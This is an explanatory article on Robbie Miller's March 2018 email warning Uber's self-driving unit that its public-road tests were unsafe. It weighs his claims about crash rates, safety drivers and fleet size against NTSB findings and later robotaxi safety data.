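# Robbie Miller's March 2018 email warning Uber about unsafe self-driving tests

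## Who wrote the email, who received it and how it became public

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving vehicle unit, sent the unit's leaders an 890-word email warning that its tests on public roads were unsafe. Five days later one of the unit's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The email became public in December 2018, when the technology news site The Information published it in full. Because Miller wrote it before the crash, the email is evidence, unaffected by hindsight, of what Uber's managers had been told about the dangers of their programme.

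### Uber's self-driving unit in early 2018

Miller worked in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a wholly owned subsidiary that built and tested self-driving cars and trucks. Much of what the public knows about how ATG was organized comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but does not assign legal blame. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, ATG began in 2015 and grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 by the time of the crash. Noah Zych, ATG's head of system safety, was a member of the group that carried out the inquiry.

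ATG had five sites. Pittsburgh, the headquarters, and San Francisco did the core development work. Toronto did research, Detroit worked on the vehicles themselves, and Tempe was for road testing. The first test cars were Ford Fusion saloons, followed by Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicles. The trucks were tractor units in the heaviest American weight class, above 33,000 pounds (about 15 tonnes).

Tempe alone had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers. Safety drivers, whom Uber called "vehicle operators", were employees who sat at the wheel of a test car and had to take over when the software failed. A site manager and 16 supervisors, called "flight managers", oversaw them. The drivers worked in ten teams, named Alpha to Juliet after the aviation alphabet. On the busiest days, the first team started at 5 a.m. and the last finished at 3:30 a.m. the next day. They did most of their driving on one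 11.2-mile route through downtown Tempe, which the staff had driven thousands of times. Until November 2017, the test cars also picked up paying Uber customers.

A shift began with a briefing on the latest software changes. The safety driver then took a car out in "autonomous mode", meaning that the software controlled it. Uber required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. If the car did anything unsafe, such as running a red light or straying into another lane, the driver had to steer or brake at once, which is called a takeover. Staff also used a tablet in the car to mark software errors and near misses for engineers to study. Each shift ended with a 10- to 15-minute debriefing with a supervisor. After a serious problem, managers could order a grounding, in which all test cars stop driving until somebody has reviewed the problem.

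Two people originally shared this work. A second operator sat beside the safety driver, called out road signs, helped navigate, noted odd behaviour by the car and talked to the base. In autumn 2017 ATG began phasing out the second operator, leaving the safety driver alone in the car. The driver in the Tempe crash switched to working alone on 25 October. The change increased ATG's risk of automation complacency, in which a person pays less attention while supervising a machine that usually works.

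ATG had a technical team for system safety, but the NTSB found no separate division for operational safety, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. An employee who thought the daily running of the tests was dangerous had no office responsible for handling that concern, which helps to explain why a complaint about road tests might go straight to senior executives.

### Robbie Miller

Miller managed test operations for Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, according to Fleet Owner's *Pronto elevates Miller to CEO after Levandowski indictment* (2019). He then worked at Otto, a self-driving truck start-up, before moving to Uber. Anthony Levandowski, a leader of the Google project, founded Otto in 2016 and soon sold it to Uber.

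Sources describe Miller's job at Uber differently. The news site MyJoyOnline called him operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, and Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, called him head of truck operations. The Information, which broke the story, described him as a manager in the testing-operations group. Most likely he ran test operations for the trucks, which would fit all three descriptions. If so, colleagues were responsible for most of the cars he complained about, and he had no failures of his own to excuse by blaming the software or the drivers. But he may have known about some of the incidents only from logs and conversation.

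The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* reported that Miller left Uber three days after sending the email, which would have been 16 March, two days before Herzberg died. Gizmodo added that he was leaving for another job, so he had probably arranged his departure before he wrote the email. Nothing suggests that Uber forced him out over it.

By December 2018 Miller was working for Levandowski again, at a trucking start-up called Pronto, where he became chief safety officer. Pronto was developing Copilot, a system that steers, brakes and keeps a lorry in its lane while a human driver stays responsible. In August 2019 federal prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing, or trying to steal, trade secrets from Google. Levandowski stepped down as chief executive and Miller replaced him. In an interview for CCJ's *New Pronto CEO*,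 Miller said he would also remain chief safety officer.

It is unclear where Miller works in 2026. Pronto has moved on to driverless haul trucks for quarries, and a Business Wire announcement names the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials as a customer. Levandowski has joined Atoms, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick's company. Uber has invested $100 million in Atoms, according to *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026).

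### The email and its recipients

Miller sent the email to seven people, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president for software. The software was one of the two things Miller blamed for the accidents. The other five recipients were executives and lawyers. The address line does not show whether any of the seven read the email before 18 March. None of them reportedly replied to Miller, though his own superior told him that the team would look into the matter.

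Miller wrote that the test cars were having accidents far too often, because of bad driving by the people at the wheel or faults in the technology. He said that managers left serious incidents unexamined for days or weeks, that some safety drivers lacked proper vetting and training, and that those who repeatedly drove badly seldom lost their jobs. "This is not how we should be operating," he wrote. He asked Uber to run far fewer cars, put a second person back in each one, stop testing after accidents, review every incident at once and let junior staff halt the tests. His underlying complaint was about ATG's safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation handles risk. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quoted his call for "a culture rooted in safety".

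### Publication and corroboration

Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, broke the story on 10 December 2018 under the headline "How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster". He attached the email to the article. Other outlets followed within a day or so. The timing was awkward for Uber, which was waiting for Pennsylvania's permission to put its cars back on the road in Pittsburgh.

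Gizmodo reported that The Information had corroborated the email's assertions with 15 former and five current Uber employees, which is a lot of people for a news story about the inside of a secretive programme. This makes it very unlikely that Miller invented his complaints or was the only one who held them. The current employees' accounts carry more weight because they risked losing their jobs.

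However, the total of twenty people doesn't show which of the email's claims each person confirmed, or whether they had seen the events or heard about them at work. One witness who was in the car is enough to confirm a specific incident. The claims about frequency are harder to confirm, because nobody can establish from memory how often a fleet of cars was damaged in a given month; that takes a complete log. The former employees' accounts also call for some caution, because Uber had dismissed the Tempe staff on 1 June 2018. By December, a large group of people therefore had both first-hand knowledge of the tests and a reason to resent the company. It is unknown how many of Efrati's 15 came from that group.

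There is little doubt that the email is authentic. According to *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash* (Linder, 2018), Uber told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that a manager had replied to Miller and that his concerns had been included in its safety review after the crash. Uber would not have described its reply if it believed the email was fake. Miller's email was also not the first public account of trouble at ATG. In March 2018, more than eight months before the email became public, Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber's cars failed more often than its competitors' and that the company had cut back some of its safety precautions.

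News outlets made mistakes as the story spread. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* dated the email to February instead of 13 March, probably because Miller had complained about damage to cars during February. Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* said he was involved in developing the robotaxis, but the better evidence indicates that he worked in truck operations. The headline on Sherman's article put Herzberg's death in April, although the text gave the correct month. The Australian edition of Gizmodo altered Miller's words inside quotation marks, changing miles to kilometres and "sidewalk" to "footpath".

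### Do his ties to Uber's rivals weaken his testimony?

Miller had reasons to think badly of Uber. He had worked for Levandowski at Google and at Otto, would soon work for him a third time, and in 2019 told CCJ that Levandowski was "a friend". Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over technology that it accused Levandowski of stealing, and Uber fired Levandowski when he declined to testify. The companies settled in February 2018, a month before Miller wrote his email, and Uber gave Waymo a stake worth about $245 million. In the email, Miller also held up Waymo, his former employer, as the model of how to treat a serious incident.

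He later had a commercial interest as well. When Pronto made him chief executive, its press material mentioned the "whistleblower" email, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Autonomous Trucking Startup's New Chief Is 'Closing the Curtain on Safety Theater'* (2019). Pronto was selling a driver-assistance system to haulage firms and presented itself as the honest alternative to an industry that put hype before safety, so stories about reckless self-driving tests helped its pitch.

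Most of this concerns how people used the email after December 2018 rather than what Miller wrote in March. He sent it privately to managers who could check his claims against Uber's records, which would have been a poor way to spread a falsehood. He asked for changes that would have made the programme slower and safer. If he had wanted to hurt Uber publicly, the obvious time was the weeks after Herzberg's death, but the email did not come out then. His imminent departure is harder to weigh, because it meant he had nothing to gain at Uber by writing but also little to lose if he exaggerated.

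His later statements do not look like a grudge against one company either. Streetsblog SF's *Brake Time* (2019) reported his argument that the whole industry was testing dangerously. He calculated that self-driving prototypes had 4.3 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.5 for human drivers, even though the prototypes had professionals at the wheel to prevent crashes. That criticism suited Pronto, but it applied to every company testing self-driving cars, including Waymo, one of the largest.

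These ties should count most against the email's comparison with Waymo, where Miller was praising a former employer based on experience from before his time at Otto. They should count somewhat against his general judgments, such as how bad the safety drivers were, and least against his accounts of specific incidents, which Uber could check against its logs.

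## The damage, near misses and ignored incidents he reported

Miller supported his complaint with four rates and three incidents. The rates cover events of very different severity, from a safety driver briefly taking the wheel to a car hitting something.

### What the four rates count

MyJoyOnline quoted Miller as writing, "A car was damaged nearly every other day in February," and "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." The two figures measure different things. Damage to a car includes damage somebody else caused, such as a driver rear-ending it at a traffic light. "Hitting things" suggests that the test car did the hitting, and could include bumping a kerb without leaving a mark. Neither sentence separates the miles the software drove from the miles people drove. Miller blamed both the operators and the technology, so he probably had both kinds of driving in mind.

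The other two rates, near misses as often as every 100 miles and a takeover every one to three miles, appeared in The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision*. Smart Cities Dive also attributed the takeover rate to Miller's email. The near-miss rate is less clearly from the email, because The Verge paraphrased it and added "reportedly". The Information may have learned it from other employees.

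Many takeovers are harmless. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's final report on the crash, describes two icons that the car's tablet showed after a safety driver took control: "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a non-hazardous one, usually odd behaviour by the software. A near miss is rarer and more worrying because it almost became a collision. Together, the rates imply about 150 near misses, and between 5,000 and 15,000 takeovers, for every object that a car hit.

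### The rates as daily numbers

In December 2017 Uber announced that its self-driving cars had driven 2 million miles, 100 days after they reached 1 million, according to The Verge. At that pace of about 10,000 miles a day, one hit per 15,000 miles would mean about 19 hits in the 28 days of February. Damage "nearly every other day" would mean about 14 cases that month.

| Event | Rate | Per day, at 10,000 miles | In 28 days |
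|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to a car | Nearly every other day | About 0.5 | About 14 |
| Hitting something | Every 15,000 miles | About 0.7 | About 19 |
| Near miss | As often as every 100 miles | Up to 100 | Up to 2,800 |
| Takeover | Every 1 to 3 miles | 3,300 to 10,000 | 93,000 to 280,000 |

The figures of 14 and 19 are similar, and small adjustments would close the gap. Some hits may have left no damage. The fleet may also have driven less in February than in the autumn. At 7,500 miles a day, one hit per 15,000 miles gives exactly 14 for the month. But mileage may have risen instead, since Business Insider reported that putting one person in each car rather than two let ATG log more miles without hiring more drivers.

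The match shows only that Miller's numbers were consistent, not that they were right. He may have calculated one from the other by dividing the month's mileage by the number of damaged cars.

One hit per 15,000 miles equals about 67 per million. In a 2019 calculation reported by Streetsblog SF, Miller put property-damage crashes at 22.9 per million miles for self-driving prototypes generally and 17.7 for human drivers. Uber's rate would therefore have been about three times the industry's and nearly four times that of ordinary motorists. The comparison probably makes Uber look worse than it was, because few motorists report minor scrapes, such as hitting a kerb.

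### Evidence for the near-miss and takeover rates

Internal Uber documents from early 2017, obtained by the technology news site Recode, offer a rough check on the takeover rate. Morris (2017) wrote in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that Uber's cars needed human help far more often than competing systems. They could not go a mile without it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber's self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents*. A takeover every one to three miles a year later would be a modest improvement.

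A press report published after the crash gave a better figure. The report, quoted in Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018), said that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per "intervention" in Arizona. If the true rate was one to three miles, Uber was much further from its target than "struggling" suggests. Perhaps Uber left routine takeovers out of its target while Miller counted them all. Arizona may also have been easier than Pittsburgh, since the fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times.

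The 2017 documents fit the near-miss rate better. They included figures for "critical" interventions, in which the car would have hit a person or caused more than $5,000 of damage had the driver not stepped in. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* gave the average distance between them as 125 miles at the start of February 2017, 50 a week later, then 160, 115 and finally 196 in the week of 8 March. A near miss every 100 miles falls within that range, so Miller's figure is believable for this fleet. Either the cars had barely improved in a year, or his definition of a near miss included milder events than Uber's definition of "critical".

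### The three incidents

The best-documented incident happened in Pittsburgh. According to Linder, one of Uber's Volvo SUVs swerved onto the sidewalk and kept going. Miller wrote that it "drove on the sidewalk for several metres". The Drive reported that managers "essentially ignored" the incident for days, until Miller raised it with other managers. It is not known what they told him.

The exact date is also unknown. The headline on Linder's article placed the incident "just days before" the fatal crash, but Miller complained about the delay on 13 March, so it must have happened some days before then. The reports don't make clear whether the software or the safety driver steered the car off the road, though Miller's comment that a "vehicle exhibited" the behaviour suggests that he blamed the software.

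An earlier incident, in November 2017, nearly ended in a collision. Miller wrote that the Uber car avoided an accident only because a driver in the next lane swerved to miss it. The Drive reported that ATG took two weeks to investigate a near collision from late 2017, almost certainly this one.

Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* added that Miller wrote a report on the November incident and urged colleagues to investigate. Somebody told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time." Packt, a publisher of programming books, is a weak source for this because it was summarizing The Information's article and got the date of the fatal crash wrong by a day. But a manager could have said this truthfully about a fleet with up to 100 near misses a day. If true, it is the most damning detail in the coverage, because it would mean that frequent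 danger had become a reason not to investigate.

Almost nothing is public about the remaining incident. MyJoyOnline counted three incidents in the email but described only two. Smart Cities Dive mentioned "a collision" alongside the sidewalk incident, which could be the remaining incident or an imprecise description of the November near collision. It is unclear how long the remaining incident went without a review, though Miller complained generally that senior managers left logs unread for days or even weeks.

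The volume of problems may explain some of these delays. Business Insider reported that software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, from minor to serious, and that Jon Thomason, one of the email's recipients, ranked them by priority at regular meetings. For weeks, attendees kept discussing cars that stopped because of tree branches. A hundred near misses a day would be 700 a week, more than any small group could study closely. That explains why a routine near miss might wait two weeks, but it is a poor excuse for neglecting a car on a sidewalk, which anyone ranking problems by danger would put near the top.

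### The comparison with Waymo

After describing the sidewalk incident, Miller wrote that if a car had behaved the same way at Waymo, his former employer, he could easily have imagined the company keeping every car off the road "for weeks or longer", according to Gizmodo. The argument for grounding every car is that all cars of the same model run the same software, so a fault that sends one onto a sidewalk could do the same to any of the others until engineers find it.

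If Uber had grounded its fleet for two weeks, it would have lost 140,000 test miles, at 10,000 miles a day, and left hundreds of safety drivers idle. Miller told an Automotive News podcast in 2019 that it was hard to bring back every vehicle and "possibly stop for weeks", as Streetsblog SF reported, but he still thought that companies had to be able to do it.

Miller said only what he would have expected at Waymo, and the press coverage mentions no case in which Waymo had grounded its fleet, so his comparison is an informed opinion. According to Packt, he also told the executives that Uber's truck project had relatively good safety procedures and its car projects did not. Uber's managers could check that comparison more easily, although Miller was praising his own side of the business.

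### The NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents

The NTSB's figures are much lower than Miller's. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the records ATG gave investigators listed 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which a test vehicle was operating in autonomous mode, excluding the crash that killed Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributed all 37 to the 40 cars in Tempe, but the records covered ATG's whole fleet.

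In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test car: 25 drivers ran into the back of it and eight sideswiped it. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a test car that had stopped. In the last two, the test car hit something. In one, it struck a bent post that leaned into its lane from a bicycle lane. In the other, the safety driver took control, steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

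The 37 events in about 18 months average two a month, compared with the 14 to 19 that Miller's figures imply for February 2018. Comparing by mileage is fairer, because the fleet drove far more at the end of the period than at the start. If the cars kept driving 10,000 miles a day after reaching 2 million in December, they had driven roughly 2.8 million miles by mid-March. That is one recorded event per 75,000 miles, a fifth of the rate at which Miller said the cars were hitting things. At his rate, there would have been nearly 190 events.

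The two accounts also differ over blame. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* concluded that the vast majority of the 37 crashes were not the fault of Uber's technology, whereas Miller wrote that accidents usually resulted from bad driving by the operator or from the technology. A 2019 essay by Miller, quoted in Mind Matters News (2019), suggests how both could be true. He wrote that self-driving cars did a "good job at avoiding collisions where they would be found at-fault" but were much worse at avoiding other preventable crashes.

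A car that brakes for no good reason can cause a rear-end crash, though the law usually blames the driver behind. Engineers told Business Insider that Uber's cars sometimes stopped because the software mistook the shadows of branches for objects. Uber denied this and said the cars stopped for real branches. The NTSB did not say how many of the 25 rear-end crashes followed sudden braking, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for them.

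### What could reconcile the counts

The NTSB's count leaves out manual driving. The safety driver in the fatal crash had driven for ATG for 234 hours, 152 of them in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. If other drivers had a similar split, about a third of driving time was manual. Manual driving could then explain the whole gap only if it produced several times as many accidents per hour as autonomous driving did. That is possible, because minor knocks are common in parking and reversing, and Uber added drills in both to its training after the crash.

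Minor damage could account for much of the rest. ATG's disciplinary policy gave hitting a kerb as its example of the lowest grade of infraction, which led to extra training. A manager assessing how well people drove would count every kerb strike, but a list of crashes might omit them.

The sidewalk incident is not among the 37 events on the list, all of which the NTSB accounted for. Either the safety driver was steering at the time, or ATG did not record the incident as a crash because nothing broke. The November near collision is also missing, because no vehicles touched. The safety driver in the Tempe crash told investigators that "sometimes the vehicle would swerve towards a bicycle", Transport Topics reported, and the list would omit that too unless the car hit something. Because the count depends on how a crash is defined, it could be low even if there were many near misses.

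February 2018 may also have been an unusually bad month. If the 37 events were spread evenly over the fleet's miles, about four would have fallen in February, but the NTSB did not publish a monthly breakdown.

Finally, the records may have been incomplete, since they came from ATG and outsiders had little to compare them with. Arizona's authorities told the NTSB that they had collected no safety information from companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum. Pittsburgh announced its reporting guidelines only in 2019. Butler Eagle's *Autonomous car testing plan aims to boost public confidence* described a duty to immediately report crashes that injured someone, which would not have covered a harmless drive along a sidewalk. There is no evidence that Uber withheld crashes from the investigators.

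A combination of manual driving and minor damage seems the most likely explanation, because it does not require Miller or Uber to have misreported anything. The public evidence does not settle the question, which would require ATG's damage log for February 2018 and a record of whether a person or the software was driving each time.

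## What he said about safety drivers and test miles

"Several of the drivers appear to not have been properly vetted or trained," Miller wrote, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. He added that drivers who repeatedly drove badly rarely lost their jobs. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), he also said that operators often did not pay attention. "Several" is vague, since the workforce numbered 254 in Tempe alone, and "appear" suggests that Miller was judging from what he saw of the drivers rather than from their personnel files.

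### Vetting and training

ATG's hiring rules were not demanding. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, applicants aged 21 or 22 needed three years of driving experience and older ones needed one. They could have up to three minor traffic offences in the past three years, but no major ones, such as driving uninsured. A serious offence, such as drink-driving, ruled them out for seven years. They also had an interview and a written test, and an outside firm checked their criminal records. Uber required much the same of drivers for its ordinary ride service, who had to be at least 21, have a year's driving experience and pass checks on their criminal and driving records.

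The safety driver in the Tempe crash had two speeding offences in the two years before ATG hired her, and an older one for driving on a suspended licence. She still met the standard. The NTSB concluded that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

The evidence on vetting supports Miller most clearly on drug testing. Uber's policy required a test before employment, random tests afterwards and another after any accident. Sites applied the policy differently, and nobody who started after May 2017 took a pre-employment test. The Tempe driver, hired that June, never took a drug test for ATG, even after the crash, although investigators found no sign that she was impaired. If Miller meant drug testing when he wrote about vetting, he was right about every driver hired in the nine months before his email.

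The training was more substantial than his complaint suggests. It lasted three weeks, beginning with three days in a classroom and two days getting used to the car. In the second week, trainees practised on a closed course, where instructors used motorized dummies as pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before a final week on the road with a mentor, who could approve them or ask for more training.

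After the crash, the staff who carried out Uber's internal audit recommended reassessing how ATG chose and trained its drivers, and looking for better ways to keep them vigilant. An outside consultancy recommended proficiency tests and recurrent training. After a death, reviewers will nearly always find something to add to a training course, so these recommendations support Miller's criticism less strongly than the missing drug tests do.

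### Discipline and monitoring

Miller's complaint that Uber rarely dismissed drivers partly described the company's written policy. Speeding or running a red light, like hitting a kerb, could lead to nothing worse than extra training, and a driver risked dismissal only by offending again within 90 days. A driver who ran a red light every four months could have kept the job indefinitely. No public figures show how many people ATG dismissed for bad driving, so we can't check "rarely" directly.

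Uber put phone use in its most serious category of misconduct, along with taking drugs at work and reckless driving that caused an accident or near miss. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. That is more often than "rarely", but the disciplinary policy called for dismissing all 18. Managers may have relied on the separate phone policy, which said only that a violation could lead to dismissal.

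Those 18 are only the drivers ATG caught. Its test cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. They usually checked only after somebody reported a possible infraction. ATG recorded a check only if it found a violation, so it is unknown how many videos were checked to find the 18 cases.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's videos before the night she streamed a television show at the wheel. She had no disciplinary record, and ATG had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

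Her case does not fit Miller's account well. He said that some drivers were unsuitable or badly prepared and that managers kept them on, but she had met the hiring standard, passed the course and driven the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. A stricter dismissal policy would not have removed her, because nobody had checked what she was doing. The NTSB put more weight on the job itself, which required a person to sit alone for hours watching a car that seldom needed correcting.

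### From two operators to one

The second operator had used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. By then it had fitted the cars with a tablet that made recording events simpler, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both tasks. ATG called the change an operational decision that allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Some employees had safety concerns about the change, according to a *New York Times* report that Morris cited, so Miller was not the first to worry about it.

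ATG does not seem to have been short of drivers in Tempe. If all 254 worked 40 hours a week, as the driver in the crash did, they could have staffed each of the site's 40 cars in pairs for about 18 hours a day. Breaks, briefings and absences would reduce that, perhaps to 13 or 14 hours. Using one person per car allowed longer days or a bigger fleet, but ATG could have done a lot of testing with two.

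The NTSB agreed that the tablet had made note-taking easier. But it found that the safety driver, who was responsible for watching the road, now had more to do and had to look away from it to use the screen.

Working alone also encourages automation complacency, which sets in when a person sees few failures and comes to expect none. Researchers have found this in air traffic control and in simulations of industrial plants, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so improving a machine can make its supervisor less reliable. Complacency also tends to be greater in complex tasks, which is another reason not to give one person two jobs.

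Uber's software may have been at a stage that made it especially hard for drivers to stay attentive. At Miller's rate of one takeover every one to three miles, a driver would have stepped in about four to eleven times on each 11.2-mile lap of the Tempe route, which would keep most people alert. But Uber's reported target in Arizona was 13 miles per intervention, or slightly less than one a lap. A car near that level still needs constant supervision, but its driver can go a long time without having to step in.

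ATG's schedule added to the risk of fatigue because drivers could work for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. ATG's only guidance on fatigue was a memo in February 2018 reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being punished.

According to the NTSB, a second operator would have countered complacency by watching for hazards and, simply by being there, reminding the driver of what the job required. Having a second operator probably also made drivers more likely to be reported for using a phone. ATG encouraged drivers to report one another's infractions, and its video checks usually followed a report, but a driver working alone had no colleague in the car to make one.

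Cars with two operators could still be unsafe, because the second operator spent part of the time looking at a laptop. Some of the 18 phone violations probably also happened while cars still carried two people. But ATG removed the second operator without increasing its video checks, and the NTSB concluded that these two weaknesses made each other worse.

### Did Uber need so many test miles?

Miller thought Uber was driving much more than its engineers needed. According to The Verge, he wrote that the cars were already collecting "more than enough data", so a far smaller fleet would not slow development.

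Journalists supplied the explanation for all this driving. According to The Verge, The Information speculated that Meyhofer placed too much emphasis on miles driven as a measure of how advanced the software was. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* attributed to "Miller's email and other recent reports" the idea that managers dropped the second operator to log more miles, without separating what came from the email. No published quotation from the email accuses Meyhofer of overemphasizing mileage. Uber's wish to run more cars is consistent with the theory, but it could have wanted them for other reasons, such as testing several versions of the software at once.

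The Tempe route provides good evidence for Miller's claim about data. The fleet made about 50,000 trips along it, which would total 560,000 miles if every trip was a full lap. Safety drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing, and their training covered jaywalking. Yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be crossing the road. ATG's cars had almost certainly recorded many people doing this, but its engineers had not built the possibility into the system, so another thousand laps would not have fixed the problem.

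Events after the crash support the same conclusion. ATG stopped autonomous testing on public roads on 19 March 2018 and did not resume until 20 December. By September it had software that, in its own simulation of the crash, identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The engineers had corrected the fault without any new autonomous miles on public roads, but they knew which fault to look for because a crash on a public road had exposed it.

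Earlier figures are less clear. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber's cars increased their driving from 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 to just over 20,000 in early March, while the average distance between takeovers fell from 0.9 to 0.8 miles. But the average distance between "critical" interventions rose over roughly the same weeks. Five weeks is too short to show whether extra driving was improving the software.

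It is reasonable to test on public roads, because they produce situations that engineers have not thought to simulate. Driving is also the most direct way to show that a car is safe, although it takes a very long time. RAND, an American research institute, put the 2013 rate for human drivers at 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that its cars kill people less often than human drivers do, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. At Uber's pace of 10,000 miles a day, that would take 75 years.

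For injuries, the same calculation gives about 3.9 million miles, or 13 months. Uber could have driven that far, but the miles would have counted as evidence only if the software stayed the same. ATG changed it often, and miles driven with an old version prove little about a new one. The miles might still have helped engineers find faults, which is the use Miller's remark about data referred to. For that purpose, extra miles are worth the risk only if somebody has time to study what the cars record, and ATG was taking weeks to look at some serious incidents.

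### Miller's 2019 study

Miller made a broader case against mileage in *Closing the Curtains on Safety Theater*, an essay he published on Medium in April 2019. By "safety theater" he meant creating an illusion of safety. Companies presented their total miles as a sign of progress. According to Mind Matters' *Are self-driving cars really safer?* (2019), Miller called the total a "leading indicator" of how likely a programme was to hurt people or damage property, since every mile in an unsafe prototype is another chance to crash.

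He was just as critical of the average distance between takeovers, which the industry calls "miles per disengagement". In The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower*, he complained that companies defined disengagements themselves and left out thousands that concerned safety, which made honest companies look worse than their rivals. He also thought the measure gave safety drivers a reason not to take over when they should. Uber's 13-mile target could have had that effect, though there is no evidence that its drivers held back because of it.

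For the essay's comparison of crash rates, described earlier, Miller took the test cars' figures from reports that companies had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. He took the human drivers' figures from the Strategic Highway Research Program, a large American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' own cars. This was a sensible choice because recordings capture minor crashes that drivers never report to the police.

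The comparison still has serious limits. Test cars did much of their driving in busy cities, while the volunteers drove wherever they normally went. Miller admitted that other motorists caused some of the test cars' crashes. His rate of 4.3 injury crashes per million miles represents fewer than 30 crashes, because companies had driven only about 6.5 million supervised miles in California by November 2019. He also combined companies whose cars may have differed greatly in quality.

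An earlier study, which Google commissioned from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, had reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated 3.2 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.2 for human drivers, Digital Trends reported. Miller's figure for property-damage crashes by human drivers was 17.7, more than four times the study's figure for all human crashes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which minor bumps count as crashes. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Google was developing self-driving cars and Miller's employer was selling an alternative to them.

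### Robotaxi safety in 2025 and 2026

Much better data now exist, at least for Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, than human drivers would have had.

Waymo was assessing its own cars, but independent researchers have since found a similar pattern. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% lower, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), although the reduction in all crashes ranged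 from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.

The IIHS researchers excluded minor bumps by counting only crashes that police would normally attend. Of the 736 crashes they examined, which involved several companies' cars, 22% met that standard. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage was not available. Total miles may be a poor measure of progress, as Miller argued, but researchers need them to calculate a crash rate.

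Waymo's results show that Miller's finding no longer holds for the best robotaxis, though it may still hold for other companies. They do not refute his study, which covered several companies' prototypes at an earlier stage. In Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), David Zipper argued that the answer was still unknown. He recalled that a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco in October 2023. General Motors closed Cruise in 2024.

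Zipper wrote six months before the IIHS study, but his doubt remains reasonable when it comes to deaths. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about half a death in 50 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would be very little evidence of how often robotaxis kill.

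## What Miller asked for and what Uber did

Miller wanted Uber to drive less, put more people in each car and stop when something went wrong. News reports of the email attribute six main requests to him:

- Put two people in every car. One would watch the road while the other monitored the software and logged its mistakes.
- Cut the fleet by up to 85%. "I suspect an 85% reduction in fleet size wouldn't slow development," he wrote.
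- Stop testing after every accident.
- Review every incident "immediately", even minor ones.
- Let anyone on the project, from developers to safety drivers, ground the fleet over a safety problem.
- Give more staff access to the database of incidents.

Smart Cities Dive also reported that Miller wanted better training for safety drivers. Only Packt reports the last two requests on the list. They are probably real, since Packt was summarizing The Information's article, but their exact terms are uncertain.

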